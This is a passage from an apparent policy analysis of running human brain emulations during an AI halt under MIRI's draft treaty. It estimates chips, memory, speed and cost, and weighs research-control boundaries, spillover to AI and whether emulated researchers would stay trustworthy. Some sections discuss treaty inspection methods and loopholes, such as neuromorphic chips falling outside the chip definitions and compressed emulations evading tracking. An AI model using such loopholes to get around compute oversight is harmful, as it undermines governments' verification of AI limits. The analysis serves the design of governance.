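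Nearly all of this computation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so at most steps a given synapse receives no signal. Between signals, the synapse's state decays according to a known formula. A program can therefore ignore the synapse until a signal arrives, then calculate how far the state has decayed. At one signal a second, this takes about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, or 800 times fewer.

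The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because the neurons' voltages change constantly and chips have to send each other signals. Binder estimates a 10- to 50-fold saving. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the saving shrinks in dense, very active networks, and that most simulation software cannot yet work this way.

Binder also adds long-term learning, which both models omit, and this roughly doubles the arithmetic. The memo's central estimate is then 6 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The figure should probably be twice that, because Binder assumes that 16-bit numbers halve the number of operations, when they only make each operation faster. The number of chips would stay the same, though, because arithmetic no longer determines it.

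### Why memory sets the size

A program can ignore a silent synapse, but it still has to remember its strength, its target and its recent history. At about 20 bytes per synapse, that comes to 3.5 petabytes (3,500 terabytes) of fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes:

(3.5 × 10^15) ÷ (8 × 10^10) ≈ 44,000 chips

Binder reduces this to about 20,000 by deleting the weakest synapses until roughly 2 petabytes remain. A more drastic cut gives 10,000. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work after such deletions, and a weak synapse might be one that the person would have strengthened later through learning. If deletion does too much harm, the number is closer to 40,000.

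The largest simulation so far needed a similar amount of memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. Most of that is ordinary memory, which is slower than the memory on AI chips.

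CerebroSim can also save memory by regenerating synapses from a formula as needed instead of storing them. This is possible because its wiring is random within limits set by brain scans. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. An emulation would have to store its synapses, because there is no such formula for a real person's.

The full CerebroSim run used 18,432 nodes and sustained 24 petaflops (2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second). That is about 1 percent of those nodes' peak, as one would expect if moving data takes most of the time. Feng and colleagues don't report how the simulation's speed compared with a living brain's. A human-scale run in 2024, with simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, used 14,012 graphics chips and took about two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity.

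More detailed neurons take far more computing power to simulate. In 2025 a team used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex with 9 million detailed neurons, about one ten-thousandth of the number in a human brain. CerebroSim's neurons are simple and its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists do not yet know enough to set rules for how synapses should change across a whole brain.

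### Speed and price

Binder estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a brain. With 20,000 chips, each chip would simulate 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update their voltages at each step. A step must finish in 100 microseconds at human speed and in 20 at five times human speed, which still leaves some time for communication. At ten times human speed, it must finish in 10 microseconds, less than the voltage update alone takes.

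Binder's own figures suggest that memory bandwidth could impose a tighter limit on speed. If each synapse receives one signal a second, and each update moves 64 bytes, an emulation at human speed has to move 11 petabytes per second. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes per second, but they would manage only 10 to 30 percent of that when the data is scattered in memory. The emulation would then run at between half and 1.7 times human speed. Deleting weak synapses might raise this to between one and three times, but a higher firing rate would lower it.

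Adding chips would speed up an emulation only up to a point. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, and on LineShine a message takes slightly longer than that to cross a single link. The hundredfold speed in Salamon's talk therefore looks out of reach for clusters like these. A machine designed around the time signals take to travel in a brain might go faster, because chips that simulate distant parts of the brain may not have to wait for one another at every step. In CerebroSim, messages between processors had on average 76 steps to arrive, and the software sent them while it was calculating.

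Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Buying 20,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give would cost about $625 million. A halt could lower prices, because companies would stop buying chips for large training runs, or raise them if governments also limited production.

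### If a much simpler model is enough

These figures assume a particular level of detail. The 2008 roadmap for emulation gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP per second, depending on how much biology the model has to include. The low end is about the top speed of one H100, while the high end is far beyond any computer anyone could build with present technology.

Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, is also 10^15, but it is for the computing a program would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, whether or not it worked like one. Engineers might get from an emulation to a program that needs so little computing by training an artificial network to imitate the emulation.

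MIRI's draft would treat this as training. Suppose the imitation needs 10^15 FLOP per second to run, training takes three times as many operations as running, and the network learns from one year of the emulation's activity:

3 × 10^15 × (3.2 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

That is above the draft's threshold for monitoring. Ten years of activity would bring the total to about 10^24, where the ban begins. The finished imitation could run on a single chip outside any monitored facility, so inspectors would find copies much harder to track. Binder thinks such a network might reproduce someone's next few seconds of behavior, but doubts it would stay faithful to them over months or years.

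### An emulation under MIRI's draft

A cluster of 20,000 H100s is 1,250 times the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. Splitting the chips among many buildings would not avoid monitoring, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work on the same task. The draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of what an emulation needs.

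Someone could try to run an emulation slowly on sixteen H100s and keep most of its synapses in ordinary memory. Even if the chips never had to wait for data, the emulation would run about 300 to 600 times slower than a brain, so one day of thought would take about 10 to 20 months.

Inside a monitored facility, the question is whether an emulation counts as a training run. The draft's definition of AI covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would include an emulated person. Training is any process that optimizes an AI's parameters by a learning method. An emulation that learns changes its synapses all the time, so on a literal reading its whole life might be one training run. If every operation counted:

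10^24 ÷ (6 × 10^17) ≈ 1.7 million seconds ≈ 19 days

With twice as many operations per second, it would reach the limit in about 10 days. The draft also presumes that unauthorized AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A frozen emulation would avoid this problem because its synapses never change.

Counting every operation would defeat the purpose of the rule. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations instead. For language models, more operations usually mean more learning. In an emulation, most operations simulate voltages. An emulation running at human speed would reach the limit after 19 days, and the person would have gained 19 days of experience. A less efficient program that updated every synapse at every step would reach the limit after only nine hours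 of experience.

Governments could count only the operations that make lasting changes to synapses. By Binder's rough figures, there might be 10^16 of these per second, which would still add up to 10^24 in about three years. Using the draft's exemption provision would be simpler, since it lets the draft's technical body approve activities it considers safe, even above the ban. Either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

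Some of the draft's inspection methods would also hinder emulations. Inspectors may slow the links between chips, because a cluster with slow links can run a language model but cannot easily train one. They may also limit memory speed. An emulation needs fast links and fast memory, so its facility would have to be checked another way.

The checking would have to be good, because the same 20,000 H100s could be used to train AI. At half their 8-bit speed, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, larger than most known runs, in less than ten months.

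Inspectors could also repeat a declared computation and check whether the results match. Repeating an emulation would make the emulated person live through the same hours twice. The draft also lets inspectors switch chips off remotely. This would interrupt an emulated person, who could resume only if the facility had saved a recent copy.

### Three ways to limit chips

The table assumes 20,000 chips per emulation. The chip totals are forecasts that Binder takes from *AI 2027*.

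| Rule | H100-equivalents in the world | Emulations on 1% of them | Emulations on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored chips, production still growing | 100 million (end of 2027) | 50 | 500 |
| Stock frozen, old chips replaced | 40 million (end of 2026) | 20 | 200 |
| Chips and factories dismantled | almost none | 0 | 0 |

If each emulation needs 40,000 chips, all these numbers halve.

MIRI's draft is closest to the first row, though its executive council could cap chip production and move the world toward the second row. Under either rule, hundreds of emulations could run if governments gave them a tenth of the chips. Those chips would no longer be available for existing AI services.

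The draft would also ban research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, so emulations would have to get cheaper mainly through better software. The ban may hold emulation back less than it seems, because memory has improved slowly compared with processing speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,000 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. On Binder's figures, El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory are enough to hold one emulation without deleting any synapses, although nobody has shown that it could run one at a useful speed.

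Emulations could keep running under a freeze on AI chips only if it allowed worn-out chips to be replaced. If chips last about five years, one emulation needs 4,000 new ones a year. Under a complete ban on new AI chips, most of today's chips would probably wear out before an emulation existed, even if a crash program produced one in 15 years.

If AI chips are dismantled, no emulations can run unless the treaty makes an exception. Governments could seal away enough chips for one emulation, plus spares. Running it for 20 years would take about 80,000 chips, assuming that chips do not deteriorate in storage. But a government that seized the store could use it to train AI, which dismantling is supposed to prevent.

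They could instead rebuild the factories once a mouse emulation worked. The rough schedule for a crash program allows 7 to 21 years for the monkey and human stages. One reader of *AI 2040* guessed that rebuilding the industry and retraining advanced AI would take 10 to 20 years, so the chips might be ready in time. The factories could then also supply chips for AI.

The animal stages need far fewer chips. If the number of chips scales with the number of neurons, a mouse emulation would need about 16 H100s, and a rhesus monkey emulation, with roughly 6 billion neurons, would need about 1,500. One study found that neurons in the mouse cortex receive two to five times as many synaptic inputs as those in a monkey's, which might raise the mouse estimate to between 30 and 80. Even a treaty that destroyed nearly all AI chips could leave enough for mouse emulations.

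### Computing before the first emulation

Researchers would need a lot of computing before they had anything to run. Google used thousands of its own AI chips to trace the neurons and find the synapses in one cubic millimeter of human cortex, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. The cost depends on the software. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it performs 100,000 operations for each voxel:

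(1.2 × 10^21 voxels) × 100,000 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Running at half their 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s could trace the brain in about five months, so the chips for the emulation could do the tracing first. The draft would allow this in a monitored facility because tracing runs an already trained network.

Molecular simulations could need much more computing power. In one recent benchmark, simulating ten seconds of chemistry in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits, took about ten days on one computer. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more kinds of molecules. Binder's appendix therefore puts one useful simulation at 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, or 10,000 to a million H100-hours, even after someone adapts the software to AI chips.

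Each of these simulations is as large as a training run that the draft would monitor or, for the largest simulations, ban. But they train no AI, so the training limits should not apply to them. The draft also suggests that inspectors could restrict the chips' numerical precision to separate AI from other work.

The number of simulations matters more than the legal category. A million simulations would occupy 40 million H100s for ten days to three years. Each simulation shows the intermediate steps as well as the end state, so 10,000 might replace a million laboratory measurements. Those 10,000 would occupy 400,000 H100s for the same length of time. If chips were scarcer than that, researchers would have to rely on neurons grown in dishes.

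The training limits could apply directly to fitting the functional model to recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much computation this would take, because the amount varies too much with the model and the data. Some researchers now use gradient descent, the method used to train most modern AI, and the draft would probably count this as training. If fitting takes three times as many operations as running the model, researchers could fit a human model to only about six days of simulated activity before reaching 10^24 FLOP. For a mouse, the same limit would allow about 20 years.

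Researchers could stay under the limit by fitting one type of neuron or one small piece of tissue at a time. They would probably have to do this anyway, because they lack whole-brain recordings. But if the separate pieces did not work properly together, researchers would need an exemption to adjust the whole model at once.

### Chips built like brains

Special hardware might make emulation possible without a large stock of ordinary AI chips. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory close to the processors and doing most of their work only when neurons fire. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five of these machines would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take about 1,300, so memory is the limit here too. Existing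 neuromorphic chips also tend to use simple neurons, and the detailed model's neurons are harder to adapt to them because their voltages change continuously.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) explores a related design, in which memory is spread across the chip. Data travels a much shorter distance, so emulations might run faster. An experimental IBM machine, the INC-3000, has already simulated a small circuit of cortex much faster than real time. But memory on the chip takes up space that could hold processors. If each chip held one gigabyte, an emulation requiring 2 petabytes of memory would need two million chips.

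A treaty that dismantled the AI chip industry could still allow one factory to make chips that can do little besides simulate neurons. Under MIRI's draft treaty, these chips would need an exemption if inspectors decided that they could also run AI, because the draft bans the design of more efficient AI chips.

Neuromorphic hardware could become a loophole. The draft measures H100-equivalents partly by how fast a chip multiplies numbers, and a neuromorphic chip could score very low while simulating many neurons. The memory limit might cover a large machine, but the draft defines AI chips as a subset of chips made with 28-nanometer technology or better. SpiNNaker, a brain simulator built at the University of Manchester, uses older 130-nanometer technology. Read literally, the draft might not cover a larger machine of this kind, though its technical body could propose changing the definition.

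A chip that can run a brain emulation capable of learning can also run a network of artificial neurons that learns but isn't a copy of anyone's brain. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could reach AGI with very little computing power, even a modest neuromorphic machine might be dangerous. Manufacturers could prevent the machine from learning by fixing the strength of every synapse in the hardware, but then an emulation running on it couldn't learn either.

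## Where permitted brain research ends and forbidden AI research begins

Brain emulation and AI draw on some of the same knowledge as well as the same chips. The equations that would let an emulation learn might also help AI developers build a machine that learns as efficiently as a person. A treaty that allows brain research but forbids AI research therefore has to define the boundary between them. Article VIII of MIRI's draft tries to do this but leaves most of the hard decisions to a committee.

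### What Article VIII restricts

The article restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would make it much more capable or much cheaper to train
- training methods that work outside monitored facilities or get around the limits on computation
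- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery, stays legal if it does not push general cognitive abilities toward superintelligence.

A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. The division could propose moving the boundary later. In an emergency the technical body's director-general could move it at once, but after thirty days the change would need the approval of both the United States and China.

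The list of permitted methods, which Scher and colleagues call the AI Technique Whitelist, applies to training. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to use only methods on the list, show inspectors the code and data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. "Methods" includes almost anything that shapes a model's parameters, from its architecture to the selection of its training data. A new method would be illegal at this scale until the technical body added it to the list.

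The list exempts smaller runs, although researchers use them to develop many new methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the list applies. A treaty would have to rely on the general research ban at that scale, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

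Article VIII does not mention neuroscience or emulation, but its explanatory notes name connectomics and brain-inspired AI as fields the coalition might restrict later. An earlier, stricter version, *Article VIII* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, restricts all research into "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning", which, read literally, could include emulation itself.

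Scher and colleagues leave many definitions to unwritten annexes. When a reader asked how the research ban would work in detail, one of them replied that they had no good answers yet. Scher's later paper studies how to verify a ban and deliberately leaves the ban's scope open.

### Six test cases

No committee exists to rule on particular projects, so the classifications below are readings of the draft.

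| Activity | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping a mouse brain | Allowed | It produces a wiring map and no new way to train AI, though the coalition could restrict it later |
| Training software to trace neurons | Allowed | The software has one narrow use; large training runs need approval |
| Publishing the brain's learning rules | Disputed | The rules might show how to train general AI with far less data or computation |
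| Building a general-purpose network inspired by cortex | Forbidden | The article covers every approach to AI, including new ones |
| Compressing an emulation into an ordinary neural network | Disputed | The technique is old, but the product could be a cheap general-purpose AI |
| Editing an emulation to make it smarter | Disputed if the change is small, forbidden if it is large | The draft bans superintelligence built "by any means" |

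Even allowed activities can lead to restricted work. If developers of tracing software invented an architecture that also made general AI much cheaper to train, the division could restrict the architecture, even though the finished program would only trace neurons.

Whether a network inspired by cortex is allowed would depend more on its purpose than its design. A model that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures is ordinary neuroscience, but the same network trained to learn any task it is given would be general AI. The network that Jin, Zhu and colleagues built from the fly's wiring would probably be legal, because moving a fly's body is a narrow task. A network built from the wiring of mouse cortex and trained on a wide range of tasks would probably be illegal.

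Learning rules are the hardest case. For decades, neuroscientists have published rules for how individual synapses strengthen, and banning those now would make little sense. A complete set of rules for the cortex would be more worrying, because people learn from far less data than AI does. A paper explaining how people do this could be exactly what the article is supposed to stop. But a reviewer might not be able to tell how useful the rules were without trying them in an artificial network, and that experiment could itself be prohibited.

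### When a copy stops being a copy

Any exemption for emulations would have to define "emulation", and requiring that the program began as a brain scan would not be enough. A developer could scan someone's brain, keep its layout, and train the program on useful tasks until little of the person remained.

Researchers could end up doing this without meaning to, because they will lack many measurements and machine learning is a tempting way to fill the gaps. The forum post that makes the fullest case against emulation research warns that this kind of training finds parameters that work, whether or not they match those in the person's brain. Researchers already used similar methods to set some of the parameters in two prominent fly models from 2024, training one on a task and fitting the other to match behavior.

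A rule could allow researchers to fit a model to recordings of brains but forbid them to train it to perform tasks better. Inspectors could check this by reading the training code. The rule would make research harder, because training on tasks is often the easiest way to set a parameter that nobody can measure. A model fitted to enough recordings of skilled people might also acquire their skills without breaking the rule.

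A compressed emulation should probably lose the exemption. Its makers would train an ordinary network to reproduce the emulation's outputs, and the network could do so by quite different means. That would make it a simulation, in the terms of Zanichelli and colleagues, and the argument that emulated people start with human values would no longer apply. A compressed emulation would also be the most attractive version to steal, because it might run on one chip. A request to compress only a small piece of an emulation is more reasonable. A fast network that replaces the detailed model of one type of neuron could greatly reduce the computation emulation requires, and researchers could test it against the detailed model before using it.

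Editing raises a different problem, because the causes of the person's behavior start out intact. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The modestly smarter people that Yudkowsky and Soares want would fall well short of that, but the draft also forbids activities that materially advance toward it. Someone would have to decide how much enhancement to allow, probably before anyone knew what a given edit did.

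The draft regulates computer systems, so it would not apply to a drug or gene therapy that made a living person smarter. The same change could be legal in someone's brain and illegal in their emulation. This makes some sense, because an emulation could make a thousand copies of itself, unlike a living person.

### Partial success

The worry that emulation research will produce dangerous AI first is more than a decade old. Salamon's talk raised it, and people argued about it in early forum discussions of "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying any person's brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, clearly explains the version in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three main routes to AGI because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch,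 and so harder to align, and would lack the compassion and other safeguards that an emulation would inherit.

Eth draws the safety of brain-like AI as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first gets less safe because it is harder to understand. It becomes safer again only when it is similar enough to have human values. Work on emulation could lead instead to neuromorphic AI, which falls in the less safe middle of the curve, so Bostrom suggested that it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch, even if emulation were safer. Eth thought emulation was still worth pursuing if researchers could speed it up more than neuromorphic AI. He favored tiny probes that would measure the brain in great detail, because emulation depends more on detailed data than neuromorphic AI does, and less on understanding the brain.

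A halt removes Bostrom's alternative, since it would also ban AI designed from scratch. Eth's condition still matters, and the recent forum post argues that no emulation project can meet it. The post estimates that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving 5 to 95 percent of them would be bad. Researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a person, and AI developers will use whatever is useful to them from that work. The project could then stall after helping to build brain-like AI but before emulating anyone.

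The post also tries to rule out the obvious workarounds. A project that copied the brain without understanding it would be safer, but researchers need partial models to test their methods. They could leave out the learning rules, but an emulation that couldn't learn would be little more useful than today's language models. A single sealed project might keep its results secret for a while, but staff would leave, and rivals would benefit just from knowing that something was possible.

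The figures of 5 and 95 percent are impressions, and the order in which researchers solve the problems probably matters more than the percentage. Researchers could finish every wiring map and still know little about how a brain learns. Byrnes, who shares much of the post's concern, thinks some mapping would do more good than harm. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that small studies have already measured most of what a whole-brain map would show about it. A map would reveal more about the regions that produce basic drives, such as the desire for company, and Byrnes thinks studying them could help with alignment. Those regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterize about ten a year, so at the present pace the work would take centuries.

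The post's author is less sure but concedes that mapping alone might be acceptable. The main disagreement is about the research that would follow mapping. One reader objected that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse could run forever without becoming superintelligent. That is probably true, but mice and people have similar cortex, and an AI developer would want the mouse's learning rules, which could be used in a much larger network.

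On the rough schedule for a crash program, researchers would have the mouse's learning rules 7 to 21 years before they had an emulated person to work on alignment, or 4 to 12 years before if they skipped monkeys.

### A day of AI progress for $100 million

The usual reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to modern AI. An appendix to Binder's memo sorts twenty innovations in deep learning by how much they owe to brain research. It finds a strong influence on only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Another five have a weak connection, and thirteen have none, including the transformer. In one famous case, AI research influenced neuroscience instead. Computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, and about a decade later neuroscientists found that dopamine signals in the brain seemed to follow it.

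Binder guesses that neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, though he thinks zero is the single most likely figure. He puts relevant neuroscience spending at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so that $100 million would be about 7 percent of a year's total:

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

His high estimate is four days. On these numbers, spillover is a poor reason to oppose a $100 million grant in today's world. But the post's author fairly points out that AI developers have taken little from brain emulation so far because there has been little to take, and that a project that came close to emulating a person would offer much more.

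Binder's estimate also assumes that ordinary AI research carries on. Scher guesses, very informally, that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. Suppose AI progress fell in proportion, while neuroscience went on contributing as much as before. Of every 100 units of progress today, 3 come from neuroscience and 97 from elsewhere. Under the ban, neuroscience's share would be:

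3 ÷ (3 + 9.7) ≈ 24%, if other research fell to 10 percent

3 ÷ (3 + 0.97) ≈ 76%, if it fell to 1 percent

During a pause, brain research could go from a minor source of new AI methods to the main one even if its funding didn't grow. A crash program would cost far more. Binder calculates that spending $100 billion on brain research would produce as much AI progress as 2.1 years at today's rate. Over a 30-year pause, the AI research that survived the ban would produce about three years' worth if it advanced at 10 percent of today's rate, and 0.3 years' worth at 1 percent.

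This treats every dollar as equal, so it overstates how much some of the spending would help AI developers and understates how much the rest would. Much of the $100 billion would go to microscopes and proofreaders, which would reveal little about learning. But the money for research on learning rules would go to the part of neuroscience that AI developers could use most.

A sudden discovery could matter more than the average. Binder also considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience finds something worth five years of AI progress, and calls this generous. Over a 30-year halt, the chance of at least one such discovery would be:

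1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Sixteen H100s would need 6.3 years of progress, at threefold a year, to match a very large training run within a year. If the gain were all in training methods, it would provide most of that progress. A one-day delay is a poor guide to that risk.

The halt would give some protection too. AI companies could not legally build anything with what neuroscientists found, so the knowledge would be dangerous mainly if someone cheated or the halt collapsed. No such barrier exists today for companies like Flourish, which the post says has $500 million in funding and where one neuroscientist says the goal is to discover the brain's core algorithm. A halt that stopped such companies could reduce spillover overall, even if governments funded emulation generously, but only if the crash program kept its results from anyone willing to break the law.

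### Licenses, secrecy and staged release

Governments could allow only a few licensed institutes to study how whole circuits learn. Scher's list of 28 ways to verify a research ban includes several that would suit such institutes. Scientists would register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. AI programs could check their code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not have to read all of it. Auditors could work at the institutes full time, as inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher ranks these methods by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits, and nobody has estimated how much they would burden emulation research.

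The main drawback of licensing would probably be fewer independent attempts. A crash program would benefit from several teams building rival models, but each licensed site would need inspectors and would add another chance of a leak. Licensing would also leave out a lot of relevant work, because many small laboratories on ordinary grants study how cortex learns. Extending the rules to all of them would put research on memory loss and epilepsy under an AI treaty.

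The institutes would have to decide whether to hire former AI researchers. The draft cites a center set up in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. An emulation program could do the same for people whose AI jobs had become illegal, and would badly need their programming skills. But hiring them would put the people best able to turn learning rules into AI next to the scientists discovering those rules. Assigning the former AI researchers to imaging and tracing would be safer, at least at first.

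Secrecy would go further. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. A similar rule for findings about learning would prevent publication, but secrets can still be stolen, as when Soviet spies got the design of the first American plutonium bomb. Scher and colleagues also cite the old US export controls on encryption as a precedent. Byrnes cites controls on an algorithm as evidence against research bans, because the controls failed to stop it from spreading and a court found them unconstitutional.

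The draft's own reporting rules could spread dangerous discoveries. Each member country would have a representative in the Research Controls division, and governments would have to report accidental discoveries to the division and let it review controlled research. If researchers discovered a dangerous learning rule and reported it as required, officials from dozens of countries could learn it. The division would need to limit access to the details to a small group of reviewers, and governments outside that group would have to trust them.

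Secrecy would also make the science worse, because a sealed program would lose the kind of outside criticism that Europe's large brain projects received.

Staged release is a compromise in which institutes could publish wiring maps immediately and the equations for fast signaling after checking them, but hold back the learning rules until a human emulation had passed its tests. Outside scientists could run experiments on an emulated mouse in a monitored facility without seeing its equations. They could show that the mouse failed to learn a maze, but they would have trouble working out why.

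Withholding only the research on learning would barely affect mapping and imaging, but it could keep that research out of the open literature for 7 to 21 years. This seems better than making the whole field secret. It would work only if the learning rules were hard to discover independently. If Byrnes is right about how much small laboratories have already measured, someone outside the program might publish the rules first.

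## What emulated people could do and how the pause would end

If a human emulation passed its tests while the pause was still in force, governments would have a person in a data center who could learn and whom they could copy. Somebody would still have to solve alignment, and the first emulations would be few, expensive and able to think at most a few times faster than biological humans.

### Ten copies and a thousand

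An emulation running at one to five times human speed lives through one to five years in each calendar year. The table is based on the assumptions that an emulation needs 20,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour and that a living researcher costs $400,000 a year.

| Emulations | H100s | Yearly cost | Years of research per calendar year | Living researchers for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | $3.5 billion | 10–50 | about 9,000 |
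| 1,000 | 20 million | $350 billion | 1,000–5,000 | about 900,000 |

An hour of work from an emulated researcher would cost roughly 175 to 880 times as much as an hour from a living one. Binder's range is lower, at 40 to 200 times, because it counts every hour the chips run as an hour of work, but a faithful copy of a person would still need sleep and time off.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way around this. Operators save an emulation when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. It works better for checking a proof than for years of research, because the researcher has to remember most of what happens.

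Ten emulations would add little to the world's research. A thousand would add more, because Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier AI research, and that number cannot be increased quickly by spending more money. But running a thousand emulations would use half the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026, or a fifth of those forecast for the end of 2027.

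Emulation looks better if progress depends on a few exceptional people. An emulated researcher running at five times human speed would get 50 years of thinking done in a decade. Five living researchers could not match that if each idea had to build on the last in a single mind. Governments could also run many copies of whoever had the best ideas.

Copies would be poor at checking one another, though. Suppose a researcher has a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw in a theory. Ten researchers who erred independently would all miss it about six times in a million, while ten fresh copies of one researcher might all miss it 30 percent of the time.

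Emulation poses a more basic problem for the halt's supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is too hard for people at their present ability, and a faithful copy of a person is no more able than the original. A thousand copies running at five times human speed might just reach the wrong answer sooner. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the emulations would have to be of exceptional people or be enhanced. If they are wrong and ordinary researchers need only more time, copies would help, but so would extending the halt and paying living researchers.

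### When AI labor is cheap but cannot do the job

A frontier AI model needs perhaps 8 to 16 H100s per running copy, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. In an unrestricted race, emulations would lose to AI models, which need far fewer chips and keep improving.

A pause would stop AI from improving. Governments would still have the AI that existed when the pause began, but they would have paused at that point because they did not trust AI to solve alignment, or thought that a system able to solve it would be too dangerous. Running two thousand more copies of the same model would not change their minds. They would use the existing AI for programming and routine analysis, and compare emulations mainly with living people.

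How much the comparison weakens depends on how capable AI is when the pause halts its development. Under Plan A, governments would already have AI as capable as the best human experts, so their only reason to pay for an emulation would be that they trusted it more than the AI.

### Whether the copies would stay trustworthy

Binder warns that slightly wrong learning rules could change a person, a risk that matters most for emulations that have to work for years. Variation in even a single enzyme, COMT, measurably affects how people think.

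Even perfect copies would change with experience. Shulman proposes that operators exhaustively test the saved state, using staged situations and direct observation of the simulated brain, until they know its loyalties. They would then delete each working copy before its values could shift, and start a fresh one from that state.

Resetting an emulated person to the same saved state works for a guard or an inspector. Weekly resets would also keep a researcher from drifting, but they would erase whatever the researcher had learned. Alignment research needs years of learning, so emulated researchers would have to be allowed to change.

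Governments could save an emulated person's original state as a reference. They might wake the original for an afternoon, let it question the copy that had been working for ten years, and ask whether it still trusted the copy's judgment. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that digital error correction could preserve a mind almost indefinitely, so people could keep consulting it about new choices. But the original might not understand what its older self had learned. People have the same difficulty checking an AI's work, though the gap in understanding would be smaller between the original and its copy.

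Raising someone's intelligence is a bigger change than any drug makes. Salamon warned that edited brains could "become inhuman fast." Nobody knows which changes to a brain would improve judgment without changing kindness.

Supporters reply that a human mind still starts much closer to human values than an engineered AI does. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of forum essays on AI and ethics, counters that having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires. Stalin had human desires, and people would not need locks or police if everyone cared about what others want. The essay concludes that even a very moral person might become an autocrat if they were far more capable than everyone else, and that only an aligned superintelligence could keep enhanced uploads honest. The plan for the pause assumes the opposite order, in which uploads come first and align the superintelligence.

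The argument is strong against giving one person enormous power but weaker against the first emulations, which would run at about human speed on chips that inspectors monitored and would have less power than a head of government. The essay also grants that most people have a conscience and are less misaligned than an AI that cares only about making paperclips. That may be enough of an advantage for someone whose main fear is extinction.

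### Enhancing many people slowly

The defender of uploading who wanted to enhance many different people slowly and together did not say how to do it. For example, emulations of fifty volunteers from different countries could run on a million H100s. Researchers would make a small change to a few of them, and the rest would work alongside those few for two subjective years. The group would then decide whether to keep the change and offer it to everyone.

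Ten such rounds would take 20 subjective years, which is four calendar years at five times human speed and 20 at human speed. The observers would never be more than one step behind the people they were judging, an advantage over asking unenhanced people to judge a superintelligence.

Some faults would take longer than two years to appear. The enhanced members might also become better at persuading the others before they became wiser. If a change went wrong, restoring someone's earlier state would erase everything they had lived through since. The person might refuse, and the group would then have to decide whether to force them.

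The slow pace also depends on nobody else going faster. A comment on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* describes a scenario in which one government or company uses only faithful copies of people, while another builds custom minds that can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. Competition would push the first to do the same. MIRI's draft would forbid such large changes, but inspectors would have to recognize them.

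### Who would own the hardware

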